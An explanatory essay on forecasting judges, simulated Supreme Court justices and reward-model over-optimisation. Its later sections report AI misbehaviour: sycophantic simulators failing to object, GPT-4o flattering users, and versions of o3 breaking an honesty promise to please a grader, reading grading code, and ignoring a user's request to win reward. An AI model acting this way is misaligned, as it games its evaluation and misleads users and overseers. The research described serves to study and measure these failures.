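A client choosing between courts wants to know how the same case would go before each judge. Accuracy figures don't show this, even when they are reported honestly. Two judges' records may differ because the judges decide differently or because they heard different cases, and a model can predict both judges well without distinguishing between these explanations.

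### The French ban

France banned the profiling of named judges and court clerks in a justice reform of March 2019. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban that month. It reasoned that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to strategic choices of court.

Pressure from a published ranking may lead a judge at the bottom to change future decisions to look more normal, regardless of the merits of the cases. When each judge has few cases, rankings also partly reflect luck, so some judges would get an undeserved reputation for harshness.

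But the same kind of analysis exposed the gaps between asylum judges in Miami and the racial disparities in New York bail decisions. Both studies had to link decisions to individual judges. Researchers in France can still do some of this with pseudonyms, as Zambrano did with the custody rulings, but then the public can't identify the outlier. Large law firms also know the local judges from experience, so a ban on analysing names keeps that knowledge from everyone else but not from them.

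The ban may also be easy to get around. In a small court where one judge handles all the custody cases, the court and the date are in effect enough to identify the judge, and a model can use both. We don't yet know whether the law has reduced court-shopping or pressure on judges, so the strongest claims on both sides are still conjecture.

### Rehearsing before simulated justices

Lawyers who can't choose their judge can still practise on a model of that judge. Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, prepared with a customised version of the legal AI system Harvey. Katyal said in a TED talk that the system had learned from every question a justice had asked in 25 years. According to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric*, Katyal credits the system with finding an argument that could win over Chief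 Justice Roberts.

One case can't show that the rehearsal helped, since Katyal had argued more than 50 cases before the Court and might have found the argument anyway. Josh Blackman, the founder of FantasySCOTUS, objected that many of Harvey's predicted questions matched the real ones only in topic.

Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested the idea more systematically. They gave language models the facts of a Supreme Court case, the legal question and the transcript of the argument up to some point, then asked them to produce what a particular justice would say next. They tried five models with several prompts, and also built versions of three models that could search the case files and look up the justices' voting patterns.

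People found the simulated remarks realistic when they compared them with real ones. The best simulator won 56% of its comparisons, counting ties as half, while the justices' real words won 41%. The researchers had told the simulators to probe the lawyer's argument, whereas real justices sometimes make procedural remarks, so this doesn't mean that the simulator's questions are better than a justice's.

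The simulators were also fairly good at covering the legal issues that the justices raised, and five of the eight touched on more than 60% of them. When an issue counted only if the questions covered every part of it, the best simulator reached 41%, which fits Blackman's complaint. The simulators' questions were less varied than the justices' and mostly fell into one or two categories. In a summary of the work, *Facts & Fictions* by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues adds that the simulators almost never posed hypothetical cases, which justices often use to test how far a lawyer's rule would go.

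The simulators failed most seriously when the researchers changed the lawyer's last answer to something outrageous. When the lawyer broke courtroom decorum, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When the lawyer baited the justice politically or began arguing for the other side, the simulators objected less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user even when the user is wrong.

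A simulated justice can sound harsh and still miss a lawyer's mistakes. The simulated questions were more combative on average than the real ones, so testing tone alone would not have revealed the problem. A lawyer who rehearses until the simulated justice stops objecting may have learned only which mistakes the simulator misses.

The study used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, so current simulators may do better. It also didn't measure whether lawyers argued better after practising. If practice does help, it favours lawyers over judges. According to TaxProf Blog, a justice leaves decades of questions and opinions to learn from, while most Supreme Court advocates argue only five to twenty cases.

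### What courts can withhold

Justice Sotomayor is one of the two justices whom Stiglitz's model predicted best. At the University of Alabama School of Law in April 2026, she said that successful forecasts showed the justices were "way too predictable" and might not be opening their minds enough to new ideas. The Washington Examiner reported her remarks in *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

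She may be right, but the forecasts alone don't show it. A justice who applied clear rules with an open mind would also be predictable, and much of the models' accuracy comes from how often the Court reverses.

Stiglitz thinks some predictability is good, because people can obey the law more easily and settle hopeless disputes early. The danger is that people rely on forecasts too much. In the early 1950s, a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted defeat for the plaintiffs in *Brown v. Board of Education*, whose victory ended legal segregation in schools. If lawyers drop such cases, courts get fewer chances to change the law. Judges might also defer to a confident forecast. Roberts has said that going against one could take "a great deal of courage".

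Stiglitz therefore proposes that courts control what forecasters can learn, in three ways:

- **When to name the panel.** The appeals court in Washington names its judges about two months before argument, and three other federal appeals courts wait until that morning. Moving the date is easy and doesn't change how judges work. It would do nothing at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally sit.
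- **Whether to sign opinions.** Unsigned opinions give a model less to learn about each judge, but they may also change how judges write and decide.
- **Whether to publish dissents.** The Court of Justice of the European Union doesn't publish them, which removes the individual votes that a judge-specific model needs. Stiglitz calls this a dramatic step for a country like the United States.

The last two would be less effective than they seem, since Hangartner and colleagues could infer Swiss asylum judges' leanings without published votes. Secrecy also blocks research into bias, much as the French ban does. Naming the panel late avoids this problem because the full record still becomes public after the decision.

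### Optimising against a reward model

A developer can exploit a reward model's errors without meaning to. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The winning answer's score will average about 3.5, but its true quality will average only about 1.8. The rest is error, because answers that the model overrates are more likely to get the highest score.

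In this example the chosen answer is still much better than average. Harder optimisation can make answers worse if the reward model gives points for something harmful, such as padding. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they kept the best of many answers, the large model's score followed this curve:

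true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks when d is α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. Training the smaller models on more data delayed the damage. But the experiment shows a gap between two models, so a person might have judged the later answers differently.

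Over-optimising for raters' approval can make a model sycophantic when raters enjoy agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users excessively. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI's tests before release hadn't prevented the flattery, which was obvious once the public used the model.

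A judge's quirks may also spread less visibly. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether a hidden trait of an AI judge can reach another model through the judge's scores. In one version of the experiment, the trained model shifted towards the judge's trait in all eight pairs of training runs. But in a condition involving elephants and tigers, the model shifted the opposite way, though only with the wording used in training.

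### Models that work out what the grader wants

In these examples, training can lead a chatbot to exploit a reward model's errors even if the chatbot has no information about the reward model. A more capable model might reason about how its work will be scored and aim for a high score. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). Reward-hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, like a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means working out what would score well and doing it. A model that decides not to cheat on a test only because the grader would detect it is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

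Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as with the accurate and the alarmist bail judge, a model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were swapped. If the model's behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference across both copies, the model is sensitive to the grader.

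The team first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developers. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

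| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain why the difference grew. The 87% is close to how often the later version broke the promise before reading any documents.

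The same trend appeared, on average, in 14 sets of programming tasks that tested harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

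This evidence comes from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues also say they can't rule out that differences between the documents favoured one side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Both results may be right, because the models and their training differ, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

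Withholding information about a grader, as a court might withhold the names of a panel, may not stop an AI system from optimising against it. In some tests, versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. In another case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had data suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones, and it disregarded the request.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

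Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 rounds on one task whose grader likes long answers. Writing at length is rewarded in all 1,000 rounds, so the model never needs to work out what the grader likes. If the rounds are instead spread over 100 tasks whose graders like different things, a habit that suits one grader is rewarded in about ten rounds, while working out what the current grader likes can be rewarded in all 1,000.

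*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Højmark and colleagues' results fit the theory but don't test it, because the later versions of o3 had received more training and nobody varied the variety of that training separately. A proper test would hold the amount of training fixed and change only the number of different tasks.

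### Do rater-specific models make this worse?

A reward model trained on pooled ratings dilutes the quirks of individual raters. If one rater in 100 gives two extra points to answers that quote the rater's own words, the quirk adds only about 0.02 to the average score, so a chatbot gains little from exploiting it. A model of that rater alone would add the full two points. Pooling doesn't protect against biases that most raters share, such as a liking for length or agreement.

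Rater-specific models also learn from less data, so their errors are probably larger and easier to exploit. On PRISM, personalised reward models have barely beaten pooled ones, which suggests they have learned little about real differences between people. A chatbot heavily optimised against such a model might mostly exploit its mistakes about the rater.

If van der Weij and colleagues are right about the effects of varied training, training one chatbot against many rater-specific models could teach it to work out who is grading and say what that person likes to hear. The raters would grade slightly differently, so this would be the most reliable strategy. This is conjecture, because the theory concerns varied training in general and nobody has shown that different raters have the same effect as different tasks.

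The counterargument is that developers need to see a quirk before they can correct it. A pooled model blends the rater who likes being quoted into the average, while a rater-specific model gives quotations an unusual weight for that rater, which a developer could notice. The developer can then ask the rater whether quotations should count, and remove the bonus if the rater says no. If the rater says yes, pooling would have erased a real preference.

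Separate models of each rater can also be checked against one another. If an answer scores extremely well with one rater's model and poorly with everyone else's, the chatbot may have exploited an error in that model, or the rater may have unusual tastes. A person can look at the answer and decide which. This check won't catch a flaw that all the models share. Anyone who obtains the models can also use them to work out how to manipulate each rater.

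Which effect is larger probably depends on how developers use the models. To test this fairly, researchers could train one chatbot against a pooled model and another against rater-specific models, with the same amount of optimisation, then give the raters time to check the facts before judging the answers. Until someone runs that experiment, using rater-specific models to inspect and question raters' choices looks safer than training a chatbot against them.
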